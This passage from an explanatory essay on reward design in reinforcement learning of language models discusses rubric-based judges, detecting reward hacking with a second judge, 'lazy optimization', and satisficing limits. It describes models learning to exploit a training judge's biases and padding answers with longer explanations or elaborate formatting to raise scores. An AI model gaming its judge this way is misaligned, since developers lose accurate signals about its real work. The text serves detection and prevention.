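A developer can at least detect the problem by testing with a different judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger model from another family to grade new answers every 20 updates and tracks the gap between its grades and the training judge's. A growing gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge, since a judge that is always slightly too generous would create a constant gap. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately gives judges known biases to test whether methods detect when a model exploits those biases.

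Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In each run, this likelihood peaked within 100 updates of the point where the stronger judges' grades peaked. The training judge's grades kept rising until about the end, so they gave no sign that training should stop.

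Changing the rubric during training, as Li and colleagues do in EvoRS, can correct some of these faults as they appear, but someone or something still has to detect them. If no available judge can tell good work from better, an open-ended score will mostly reward whatever the judge happens to notice. A pass mark based on simple checks would then give the model less information but would also mislead it less often.

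### Gains that nobody needs

A score can be accurate and still reward the wrong thing. Suppose a company runs the purchases program once a night. Cutting its running time from 0.9 to 0.08 seconds has almost no value, but an open-ended score would reward it even if the program became harder to read or used ten times as much memory.

Some measured gains come only from the easy parts of a task. *Kevin* describes models that sped up the simple steps of a calculation but not the slow step, which was the one worth improving. *Dr. Kernel* calls this "lazy optimization" and treats it as separate from cheating, because the program does get faster. To prevent it, *Kevin* gave no reward to programs that left any of the main steps to existing library code.

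Developers usually protect other goals by turning them into limits, such as a maximum amount of memory or a maximum working day for drivers. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) gives a theoretical reason for this. Satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one, is well defined even when several goals conflict in complicated ways. Finding the best option, by contrast, requires knowing how much of one goal people would give up for another. A developer may not know how many kilometres an extra hour of a driver's time is worth, but can still limit the working day to eight hours.

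A model that keeps shortening the routes will probably use the full eight hours whenever that helps. The developer should therefore set each limit at a level they would be happy to see reached every day. Readability is harder to protect, because it has no obvious measure to limit and a judge model may be easy to fool.

For some tasks, the final standard should be a pass mark, though partial credit may help a weak model start learning them. A payroll calculation is either right or wrong, and a program that exposes one customer's private data should fail even if an earlier version exposed a hundred customers' data. A model should also fail if it breaks a legal rule or exceeds the permissions a user has given.

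Many routine office tasks can also be finished. Once an expense report has the right amounts, categories and receipts, the company has no use for a better one. A score that kept rising after that point would have to reward something else, such as longer explanations or more elaborate formatting, and the model would learn to add them.
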